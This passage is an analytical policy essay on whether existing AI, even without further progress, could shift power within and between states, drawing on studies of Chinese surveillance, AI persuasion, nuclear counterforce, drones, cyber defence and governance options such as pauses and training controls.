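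How long chip owners could charge such prices depends on how fast others could add capacity. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Factories can't expand much faster because they need specialised machines to print the most advanced chips, and he expects only about 100 of these machines to be made a year by 2030. If existing AI were only moderately useful, that supply might soon be enough to bring prices down. If people wanted to use it for a large share of office work, the shortage could last well into the 2030s, and chip owners could take much of what employers saved on wages.

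## How existing AI could shift power within states

A government can gain power from AI that makes no money, because it can pay for the system out of taxes. Dafoe described a chain of repression with four steps: identifying people, profiling them, persuading them and using force without soldiers who might refuse. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said he didn't think it would be very hard to build a full system to monitor the public. Each step relies on different technology, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

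### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps a government prevent unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news, and compared these with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of the contracts were between facial-recognition companies and public security agencies such as police departments. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

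Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, the police there signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, against an average of 1.7.

It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police purchases can't affect. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. If facial recognition works, the same favourable weather should lead to less unrest in prefectures with more of the technology.

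The results matched this prediction. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no such effect, so better government in the prefectures with more AI probably doesn't explain the result. The estimate is imprecise, however, and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the main calculation.

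Police hiring was also lower a year after a department bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Local governments apparently needed fewer people to patrol the streets but still needed staff to analyse what the AI found.

This is some of the best evidence for the sufficiency hypothesis with an early stop date, because the police bought all these systems before ChatGPT existed. But the technology only made unrest less common, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability is mainly due to AI. They also found that companies produced about 49% more software within two years of winning a contract that followed unrest. Better software can strengthen the government that paid for it. If AI progress stopped, this cycle would weaken, but the police would keep the systems they had.

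### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Cameras can show a government where people go, but to profile opponents it also needs some idea of what they think. Messages can reveal this, but a government can collect far more of them than its staff could read. Language models can analyze the messages instead, which makes staff time much less of a limit.

Suppose people in a country send a billion messages a day, each 50 tokens long. At $0.07 per million tokens, processing all 50 billion tokens with a model would cost $3,500 a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each message could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the same work would take about 347,000 people, and the model would cost about one cent a day for each person it replaced.

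The actual cost would be higher because the model must also process instructions and write its conclusions. A more capable model might cost $5 per million tokens, or $250,000 a day. Even that would come to about $90 million a year, which many governments could afford.

Errors are a bigger problem than cost. Suppose 10,000 of the billion messages are about organising a protest, and the model finds 95% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless messages. It would flag 9,500 real messages and about a million harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flagged messages would be harmless. At two minutes per message, the police would need about 4,200 officers to check them all.

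Under the build-out version, a stronger model could check the flagged messages first, reading each one alongside the sender's earlier messages. At 5,000 tokens per case and $5 per million tokens, this would cost about $25,000 a day. If the model dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept the real messages, about half of the remaining messages would be real. But different models can make the same mistakes, so the stronger model may also misunderstand a joke that the first one misunderstood.

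A government could also skip the checking and punish everyone the model flags. This would frighten people but give them less reason to obey, because staying out of politics would no longer keep them safe.

Some opponents of a government would stay hidden however cheaply AI could read messages. Models don't help with encrypted messages the government can't open or conversations it can't record, and they can't reveal what people keep to themselves. Dafoe's research agenda mentions lie detection as one possible support for totalitarianism, but he was writing about more advanced AI.

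### Language models in censorship and policing

AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). The report draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, and was written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government set up. Chinese law makes companies censor what their users post, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI tools to do it and sell them to smaller firms.

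Companies still need human censors for cultural and political judgement, as more than 100 job advertisements showed. Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to reduce this need, so it might last much longer if AI progress stopped. Critics of the government could keep inventing code words, and if the model weren't retrained, someone would have to keep adding them to its instructions.

The Chinese government is also bringing AI into policing, courts and prisons. It is encouraging courts to let AI draft routine paperwork and recommend judgements and sentences. Ryan and colleagues fear this will make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

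Monitoring minorities is harder because most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, don't handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan well enough, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. The state is therefore funding new models to do it. This surveillance depends on "no further progress" still allowing retraining, whereas much censorship in Chinese needs only existing models.

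AI can also help officials build surveillance systems. OpenAI has banned accounts that asked ChatGPT to help design or promote tools for large-scale monitoring of social media, though they typically didn't ask it to do the monitoring. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes similar requests from another group of accounts, probably in China. OpenAI sees only how people use its own models, so we can't tell from these cases how common such requests are.

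Some repression needs very little AI. According to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), Chinese operations have used thousands of fake social-media accounts to report dissidents' accounts. OpenAI can ban the people behind such operations from ChatGPT, and it has banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people who misuse AI may use several companies' models in one operation. A government can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign company can switch it off.

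Chatbots can be censored as well as used for censorship. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. Some models refused to answer, while others left out or played down important facts, which readers are less likely to notice. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) argues that automated censorship lets the Chinese government go beyond removing unwelcome ideas to shaping how people think.

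### Persuasion in an experiment

AI can change people's minds, at least for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with several groups of people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how much more their attitudes shifted than those of a control group who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

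| Persuader | Shift in attitude, points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

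AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their minds. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

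A government may not need detailed profiles of its citizens to persuade them. Dafoe expected AI to persuade people with individually tailored messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that models could persuade people when told to provide information.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to act. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

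### From conversations to elections

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be chance. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

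As a rough calculation, suppose an election campaign persuades 5% of voters to have a conversation like these, and each point of movement on the attitude scale changes the votes of 1% of the people it talks to. Conversations held the day before the election would change about 0.65% of all votes, while those held ten months earlier would change about 0.1%. The first figure could decide a close election, but the calculation assumes that changing someone's view of a policy changes their vote just as much, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test.

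It would also be hard to get 5% of voters to take part. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people would spend 14 minutes reading messages from a political campaign. Rival campaigns could use the same models too.

General-purpose chatbots have a much larger audience, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that chatbot developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. A government that controlled the developers would have the same influence, and it could also block chatbots that argued for other positions. The effect of each conversation fades, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make up for that.

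### Force without willing soldiers

Surveillance and persuasion may not be enough for a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, so Dafoe's chain ends with autonomous weapons.

Existing AI can recognise and follow people, and drones can carry weapons. But soldiers and police who put down an uprising also have to arrest people, search houses, guard prisoners and hold buildings. There is little sign that existing robots could do this work in a hostile crowd, and Douglas's view that robots lag well behind programming agents is another reason to doubt it. A ruler who could kill protesters but not detain them would have to choose between a massacre and doing nothing. The threat of a massacre might clear the streets, but carrying it out could turn more of the ruler's supporters against him.

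A ruler only needs AI and machines to make up for the police and soldiers who refuse orders. Suppose it takes 100,000 police and soldiers to control a country. If half of them refuse, AI and machines have to make the rest twice as effective. If 90% refuse, the remaining 10,000 have to become ten times as effective, which is much less plausible with existing technology.

Surveillance could help a small loyal force do more by identifying people who are planning a protest, so that the force can arrest them the night before. The most plausible danger from existing AI is therefore a smaller, better-informed police force rather than an army of robots.

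A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines also comes to depend on the people who repair and arm the drones, keep the network running and maintain the software. There would be fewer of these people than there were soldiers, so the ruler could pay them well and watch them closely. But each could disable many machines at once and would be hard to replace.

### Who would still have to cooperate

The test for radical change within a state is whether AI lets rulers do without people they used to need. Existing AI comes closer to this for some groups than for others.

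| Group | What existing AI could do | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|
| Informers and censors | Read messages, delete posts, recognise faces | Understanding new slang, reporting private conversations |
| Police | Watch streets, suggest whom to question | Arrests, searches, guarding prisoners |
| Soldiers | Watch from the air, make some armed attacks | Holding territory, maintaining weapons |
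| Officials and judges | Draft documents, keep records, recommend sentences | Work that depends on long experience or meeting people |
| Taxpayers | Some office work | Most of what the economy produces |

Existing AI comes closest to replacing informers and censors, but a strike by censors threatens a ruler much less than a mutiny by soldiers. Officials would be harder to replace than one would guess from their paperwork, because if thousands resigned at once, they would take with them accumulated knowledge that existing AI lacks.

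Existing AI could plausibly keep some rulers in power who would otherwise have fallen, though there is much less reason to think it would keep them there permanently. It could decide the outcome when a ruler has lost too many police and soldiers to govern without AI but has kept enough to act on what AI surveillance finds. It would make little difference to who holds power if nearly all the police and soldiers stayed loyal, or if nearly all of them refused orders.

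### The same tools in other hands

Journalists, courts and opposition parties can use cheap AI too. At the price in the earlier example, a newspaper could have a model read ten million leaked pages of 500 tokens each for $350. Auditors could use AI to search government contracts for signs of corruption. To study how the state uses AI, Beraja and colleagues trained a neural network to sort the Chinese companies' software by purpose and intended customer. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

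An opposition party with the same AI models as the police is still less powerful, because only the police can demand people's messages and arrest them for what they wrote. Equal access to models matters less than whether judges can stop illegal surveillance, newspapers can report it and voters can remove the government responsible.

Such institutions don't prevent every abuse. Ryan and colleagues note that predictive-policing software has led to racial profiling in liberal democracies and automated welfare systems have wrongly pursued people for debts. They argue that these harms usually result from neglect, while those in China are deliberate. An elected government could erase this difference by weakening the courts and the press, then taking over surveillance systems that its predecessors had built for ordinary policing.

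Autocracies can last for decades without AI. The Soviet Union survived for almost seventy years using force, propaganda, censorship and human informers. So if a government with facial recognition stays in power for decades, that alone won't show that AI kept it there.

Many rulers are more at risk from their own ministers and generals than from popular uprisings. A ruler could use AI to watch these officials too, but would have to trust whoever ran the system, since that person could hide a plot or invent one.

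## How existing AI could change relations between states

Nuclear weapons limit what even a very strong country can force another to do. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, gave the example of Russia in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but when Russia's leaders care enough about an issue, they can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. If existing AI let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before they could be launched, the second country would lose that protection. World order could then change radically even if AI added nothing to economic output.

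### What a disarming strike requires

Deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States has missiles in silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China move some of their missiles around on large trucks called mobile launchers, while Britain relies only on submarines.

Dafoe claimed that existing sensors and analysis might reveal most of the submarines and mobile launchers. A year before his interview appeared, *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) had argued more broadly that technology was making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.

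*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. The table shows how many of 200 silos would survive on average if each warhead succeeded or failed independently.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left, 1985 | Silos left, 2017 |
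|---|---|---|
| One | 182 | 20 |
| Two | 166 | 2 |

The improvement came from better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation, so AI contributed little to it. Silos also have the fastest reaction time of any nuclear launcher, as AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out, so their missiles might be launched before the incoming warheads arrived.

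AI matters more for weapons that depend on hiding, but finding "most" of them, as Dafoe put it, may not be enough. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines at sea, there is still a 40% chance that at least one survives. To have a 95% chance of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.5% chance of sinking each one.

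### Missiles on trucks

Mobile launchers are the more promising target for existing AI. American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than analysts can examine, and AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to sort through it. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on.

A launcher that has been found can still drive away before a missile arrives. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be up to 10 kilometres away after ten minutes and 30 after half an hour, which makes the area to search or bomb nine times as large. Roads and terrain reduce the area, but the attacker still needs either very short flight times or many warheads.

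RAND, an American research organisation, modelled this problem. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that with missiles that take ten minutes to arrive, covering one launcher would require three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. Cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two nuclear warheads. Even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes' flight away, and a threat to use them is more believable than a nuclear threat. But even with better image recognition, an attacker would have to station weapons near the launchers in advance to strike from such short range, and the other side would probably notice.

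The defender also has cheap ways to confuse the search. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who has written about AI and deterrence with Winter-Levy, mentioned putting netting over roads and building decoys. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and an AI system correctly identifies 95% of the launchers but mistakes 5% of the decoys for real ones. The attacker then has 140 apparent launchers to hit. At three warheads each, that takes 420 warheads instead of the 3,000 needed to hit everything, but the five launchers the system missed would survive.

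The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes hiding and finding as two systems that evolve in response to each other. If AI progress stopped, the country hiding its missiles could keep changing its decoys, nets and driving routes while the searching country's software stayed the same. A paint pattern that fooled the software once would keep working. The hider would benefit less if the halt still allowed retraining, because the searcher could train a new model on the latest decoys.

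### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly listen for sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and satellite radar used to look for surface wakes. The most recent detailed assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), compares AI with quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. It finds that only one application improves detection, the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse. Sanchez calls the gains evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines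 is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better software can't do more to find submarines. A more sensitive detector finds more submarines but also gives more false alarms, and no algorithm can recover a signal that noise has drowned out. Passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better processing, because submarines have become quieter. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas are also reducing the distance at which navies can detect a submarine by sound in most of the areas it studied. Both trends could continue even if AI stopped improving.

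Stefanick also argues that new sensors help defenders more than attackers. China and Russia keep their missile submarines near home, where they can install listening devices, lay mines and send ships to drive off intruders. An attacker would have to maintain its sensors in those waters. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to hide in. Stefanick expects all three countries' submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next twenty years.

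In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned that it might become impossible to hide submarines from future sensors. But they were considering what science might achieve by the 2050s, so their warning doesn't support a claim about existing AI. One expert cited by Asia Times thinks the oceans could become transparent by the mid-2030s. The same article describes Chinese claims that a new detection system could reduce enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors and probably a large amount of data on the sounds of individual submarines.

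China has an undersea sensing programme called Transparent Oceans. In testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Horowitz (2026) discusses it as part of China's effort to modernise its undersea forces, but cautions that any conclusion is tentative because so little information is public. If such a network needs new sensors across an ocean and new models trained on secret recordings, only the retraining version of the sufficiency hypothesis could include it.

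Cote (2019) warns against generalizing about submarines, because how well one can hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. During the Cold War, for example, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. At times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, without modern AI. Trailing them did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union, which still had missiles on land.

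### How much doubt is enough

Geist and Lohn give the most direct answer to whether existing AI could upset nuclear deterrence. They drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security, at about the time Dafoe was developing his argument. They conclude that the nuclear situation would change only slightly if AI development stalled, but also write that incremental progress with existing techniques might make it practical to track and target launchers. The two statements are compatible if the first is about something like the strict version and the second is about the retraining version. Dafoe's thought experiment, which adds sensors and computing power, falls between these versions.

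They also argue that AI can be dangerous without working well. A government that believes, even wrongly, that its rival can find its missiles has a reason to build more, or to plan to fire them as soon as it detects an attack. In a crisis, it may fear that it will lose its missiles unless it uses them. A capability that almost works could be worse than one that fully works, because each side might judge it differently.

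Some of this had happened by 2018. Fear of American targeting and missile defences had led Russia to develop a nuclear-powered underwater drone to carry a large warhead to the American coast. Russia was also investing again in big silo-based missiles, which it would probably have to launch before an American strike arrived. Geist and Lohn attribute these decisions to wider worries about American technology as well as AI, so the weapons are evidence that fear can change a country's nuclear forces, but not that AI alone changed Russia's.

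Participants at the workshops thought the risk would be greatest just after AI first made something possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely, and would decline as the systems improved and people learned the systems' limits. If AI stopped improving at that stage, the risk could decline only through people's learning, which could prolong the dangerous period.

Small nuclear arsenals are the most exposed. In 2020, 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* showed that commercial radar satellites could detect a North Korean missile submarine under an awning that hid it from ordinary cameras. A country with a few such submarines and a few dozen launchers has much less margin for error than Russia. Even so, an attacker would have to be willing to risk losing a city if it had missed a single missile. Lalwani doubted that a president would accept without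 question an AI system's claim to know where all of China's weapons were. Nobody can test a disarming strike beforehand.

Missile defence could reduce the number of weapons an attacker has to find. Existing AI might help predict a missile's path or tell warheads from decoys, but software can't replace missing interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

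Existing AI could therefore plausibly make governments more nervous about their nuclear forces, and it might threaten a small arsenal. The evidence suggests that it would not make a disarming strike on Russia, China or the United States reliable. Serious doubt about retaliation could still count as radical change under the test set out earlier, but only if a government acted on that doubt, mainly because of AI, in ways that made deterrence less stable.

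### AI on the battlefield

Armies already use AI in conventional wars. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides use enormous numbers of drones, often steered by a pilot over radio. Jamming can break the connection, so some drones carry image-recognition software that keeps them on course to a target the pilot has already chosen. This needs only a small model on a cheap chip, so it is a good example of the narrow AI that Dafoe had in mind.

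The software's effect is hard to judge because manufacturers have products to sell and armies have reasons to exaggerate their successes. A claimed hit rate means little unless we know who chose which attacks to count and how often ordinary drones hit in the same conditions. By 2025 both armies had adopted drones widely and neither had gained a decisive advantage, which suggests that the benefits partly cancel out when both sides have similar tools.

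In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. The operation showed that cheap drones can threaten expensive aircraft far from the front. But it depended mainly on getting the drones close to the airfields undetected, so it is better evidence for the value of secrecy than for the value of AI. Winter-Levy cites the attack as a model for how a country might deliver a nuclear device even if its enemy had perfect missile defences.

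AI also helps armies choose targets. Israel's army has acknowledged using it to help identify targets in Gaza. Journalists have reported that officers sometimes spent only seconds checking a suggested target, while the army says that analysts examine targets independently. Software can produce a list of targets faster than people can, but that may not help an army win if the list includes the wrong people.

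Existing AI may affect relations between states most by changing how much wars cost. A small country that can make thousands of drones can make an invasion slow and expensive, but an invader's drones can also make defence expensive. Neither effect by itself changes the ranking of great powers.

### Cyberattacks when both sides have the same AI

AI that finds software flaws is useful for both attacking and defending computers, so the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found don't show which side benefits more.

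If AI stopped improving, defenders who repair their software would probably gain an advantage over attackers with time. Suppose a company's programs contain 1,000 flaws that the best existing model can find. If the company fixed 200 a month while new code added 50, it would clear the backlog in just under seven months. After that, if it ran the model on new code before releasing it, attackers using the same model would find far fewer flaws to exploit.

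The first months would be dangerous, because the company would still be fixing the 1,000 flaws and an attacker needs only one. Hospitals, power companies and small firms with old equipment might stay exposed for years. The attacker's advantage could be permanent against machines that never receive updates.

Users of the same model may also have different amounts of computing power. A model may find a flaw only on its hundredth attempt, so a government that can afford a million attempts might find what a small company missed. Even the strict version of the hypothesis allows this. An attacker might also build a better harness and keep it secret.

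The most dangerous target of a cyberattack would be a nuclear power's command system, through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might delay an order to retaliate and so gain time to find the defender's missiles.

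Disabling a rival's nuclear command networks would still be difficult. Governments protect these networks unusually well and build backups that use different software and frequencies. An attacker would probably need access for a long time, and the other side might discover the intrusion and treat it as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell commanders to fire if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

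### Which countries would use AI best

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries become powerful by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, not by inventing it or leading the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power after mechanising production across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States was better at spreading computers through its economy.

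Ding argues that diffusion depends on widespread skills. A few outstanding scientists can invent a technology, but companies need many ordinary engineers to adapt it to local problems. Good links between universities and industry help these engineers learn the same methods.

If AI progress stopped, countries would compete mainly over how widely they could spread AI through their economies, which is the contest Ding describes. No country could get ahead by inventing a better model, and published weights would let many countries start from nearly the same place. An early lead in research would matter mainly if it had left a country with more chips or more people who knew how to use AI.

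The evidence on which countries use AI most is weak. OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT subscribers doesn't show what share of a country's workers use AI or whether their employers have reorganised to make use of it. Even wide use may not be enough for a country to gain much from AI. Britain gained less from electrifying its factories than the United States did, which fits Ding's emphasis on skills.

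Even large differences in how widely countries use AI might shift the balance of power only gradually. If AI raised output by 22% in one country over twenty years and by 5% in another, the first country's economy would grow by about 16% relative to the second's. A country whose economy grows three percentage points a year faster than its rival's makes the same relative gain in about five years. A gain of this size could move a country ahead of one that was already close to it in power, but it could not turn a minor power into a great one.

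Access to chips may matter more than these figures suggest, because an agent that works for hours needs far more computing power than a chatbot. By Dylan Patel's estimates, Anthropic alone would end 2026 with at least 25 times as much computing power as most leading Chinese developers had. But this compares companies, and China as a whole has more computing power than its AI developers do.

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. The restrictions now make it harder for Chinese developers to train better models. If AI progress stopped, the restrictions would instead limit how many copies of existing models Chinese companies could run. They might also become less effective over time, because Chinese chipmakers would be trying to match chip designs that had stopped improving.

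Countries that make no advanced chips could still rent computing power or buy AI services from abroad. They would share in the economic gains but depend on suppliers whose governments could cut off access. For most of the world, this dependence may matter more than any change in the ranking of great powers.

### Acting on the belief that AI matters

AI might also change relations between states before it has much practical effect. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that an arms race can begin because each side thinks the other believes they are in one. A government that doubts AI's military value must still consider what a rival convinced of that value might do.

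Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News organisations around the world repeated it, and national security experts took it seriously. But Dafoe said the remark was apparently unplanned, made while Putin was talking to students about their science projects on television. Putin had also said that Russia would share its AI with the world, which attracted much less attention.

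Dafoe's argument about trade in the same interview depends on a real oligopoly, but his wider claim that the world order might break down requires only that people perceive AI's potential. The American chip controls are the best test of that claim so far. The government introduced them a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when language models had hardly affected the economy, so officials were acting largely on what they expected AI to do. But they also cited existing uses, including weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

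Governments have also put money into chips. In 2022 the United States passed a law providing about $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research, and China has set up large state funds for its own chip industry. Worries about supply shortages and about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would have justified some of this spending even without AI.

So far these policies have split one important industry, and China has responded with its own export restrictions on metals used in electronics. But the large economies still trade most goods with each other, and many countries buy American AI services, so the effect falls short of the threshold for radical change.

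The argument from perception would also be weaker if everyone believed AI progress had stopped. Governments now spend heavily on AI partly because they fear what a rival's next model might do. If no better model were coming, they could study the existing ones and judge their value more accurately. Military uses would be an exception, because armies keep them secret. And a government that suspected a rival of secretly continuing its research would have the same reason to race as before.

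## What follows for governance planning

Governments have to choose policies before they know whether existing AI can radically change the world or how long AI will keep improving. These two unknowns combine into four situations.

| | AI progress continues | AI progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Hypothesis true** | Existing AI causes radical change, and newer systems add dangers of their own | Existing AI causes radical change as its use spreads |
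| **Hypothesis false** | Any radical change comes from later systems | AI has the effects of an ordinary technology |

The hypothesis may be true for only some kinds of change. For example, if existing AI can help an autocrat stay in power but can't transform the economy, the upper row applies to limits on surveillance and the lower row to income insurance.

The next table compares six policies. "Now" means waiting would be harmful, "later" means a government could wait until better AI is closer, and "little" means the policy would bring only its ordinary benefits.

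| Policy | True, continues | True, stops | False, continues | False, stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income insurance and retraining | Now | Now | Later | Little |
| Competition rules | Now | Now | Later | Little |
| Limits on surveillance | Now | Now | Later | Little |
| Arms agreements | Now | Now | Later | Little |
| Cyber defence | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| Controls on training | Now | Only to enforce the stop | Now | Only to enforce the stop |

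Cyber defence is worthwhile in every situation, because models have already found thousands of serious flaws in important software. The case for controls on training depends on whether AI progress continues and hardly at all on whether the hypothesis is true. For the other four policies, whether the hypothesis is true mainly affects how soon a government should act.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the hypothesis is true and, independently, an 80% chance that progress will continue. The chance that existing AI is sufficient and progress stops is only 6%. But there is a 30% chance that the country needs income insurance now, and an 86% chance that it will need it now or later. If the insurance costs $1 billion to set up and would prevent $10 billion of harm from existing AI, it is worth setting up now, even ignoring what later AI might do.

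### Policies that work in several situations

Income insurance can replace part of the earnings people lose when they move to a lower-paid job. If it covered half the loss for two years, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year. It should pay out regardless of what caused the loss, since researchers disagree about whether AI or remote work has reduced junior hiring. Such a scheme costs little if few people lose their jobs. Retraining is riskier because somebody has to guess which jobs will last, although that would be easier if AI stopped improving.

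If AI progress stopped, market power could shift from developers to the owners of chips and data centres, so competition authorities would need to watch computing capacity as well as models.

Limits on surveillance work best if a country adopts them before the police have the system, because afterwards the officials who benefit from it would have to give it up.

Arms agreements are easier to check if they cover behaviour that other countries can see. A ban on tracking software would be almost impossible to verify, but a country might notice a rival's short-range missiles stationed near its own mobile launchers. Governments can also agree on principles that apply to any model. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

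### What a pause leaves in place

If the hypothesis is true, slowing or stopping development doesn't remove the danger, because people can keep finding new uses for the systems they have.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes what a strict halt might involve. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make training more efficient. Everyone could still run existing models, because Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. By this he means that they can't cause a catastrophe, help much in building something that could, or become capable of either after modification. Models that meet this definition can still be used to replace workers or help the police find dissidents.

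Barnett would control the training of AI models rather than their use, because a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model trained on 100,000 chips needs eight to run, a ban on training would free enough chips to run 12,500 copies of it, each serving many users.

Published weights are even harder to control. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so nobody could be sure of finding every copy. Even for an unpublished model, Barnett thinks it might be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy was gone.

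A government could also try to stop people from running models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A small company selling access to an open-weight model would probably fall below the revenue threshold, and an American law couldn't stop a foreign police force from running a model on its own computers.

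Shutting down existing AI also becomes more disruptive as more people rely on it. Barnett lists dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain it, and he thinks this dependence would be difficult to reverse. A hospital that has redesigned its work around a model, for example, can't quickly return to its old methods.

A pause would still give defenders time to repair the flaws that existing models can find, and give legislators time to write rules. But companies would also have more reason to adapt existing models, so some effects on jobs might come sooner.

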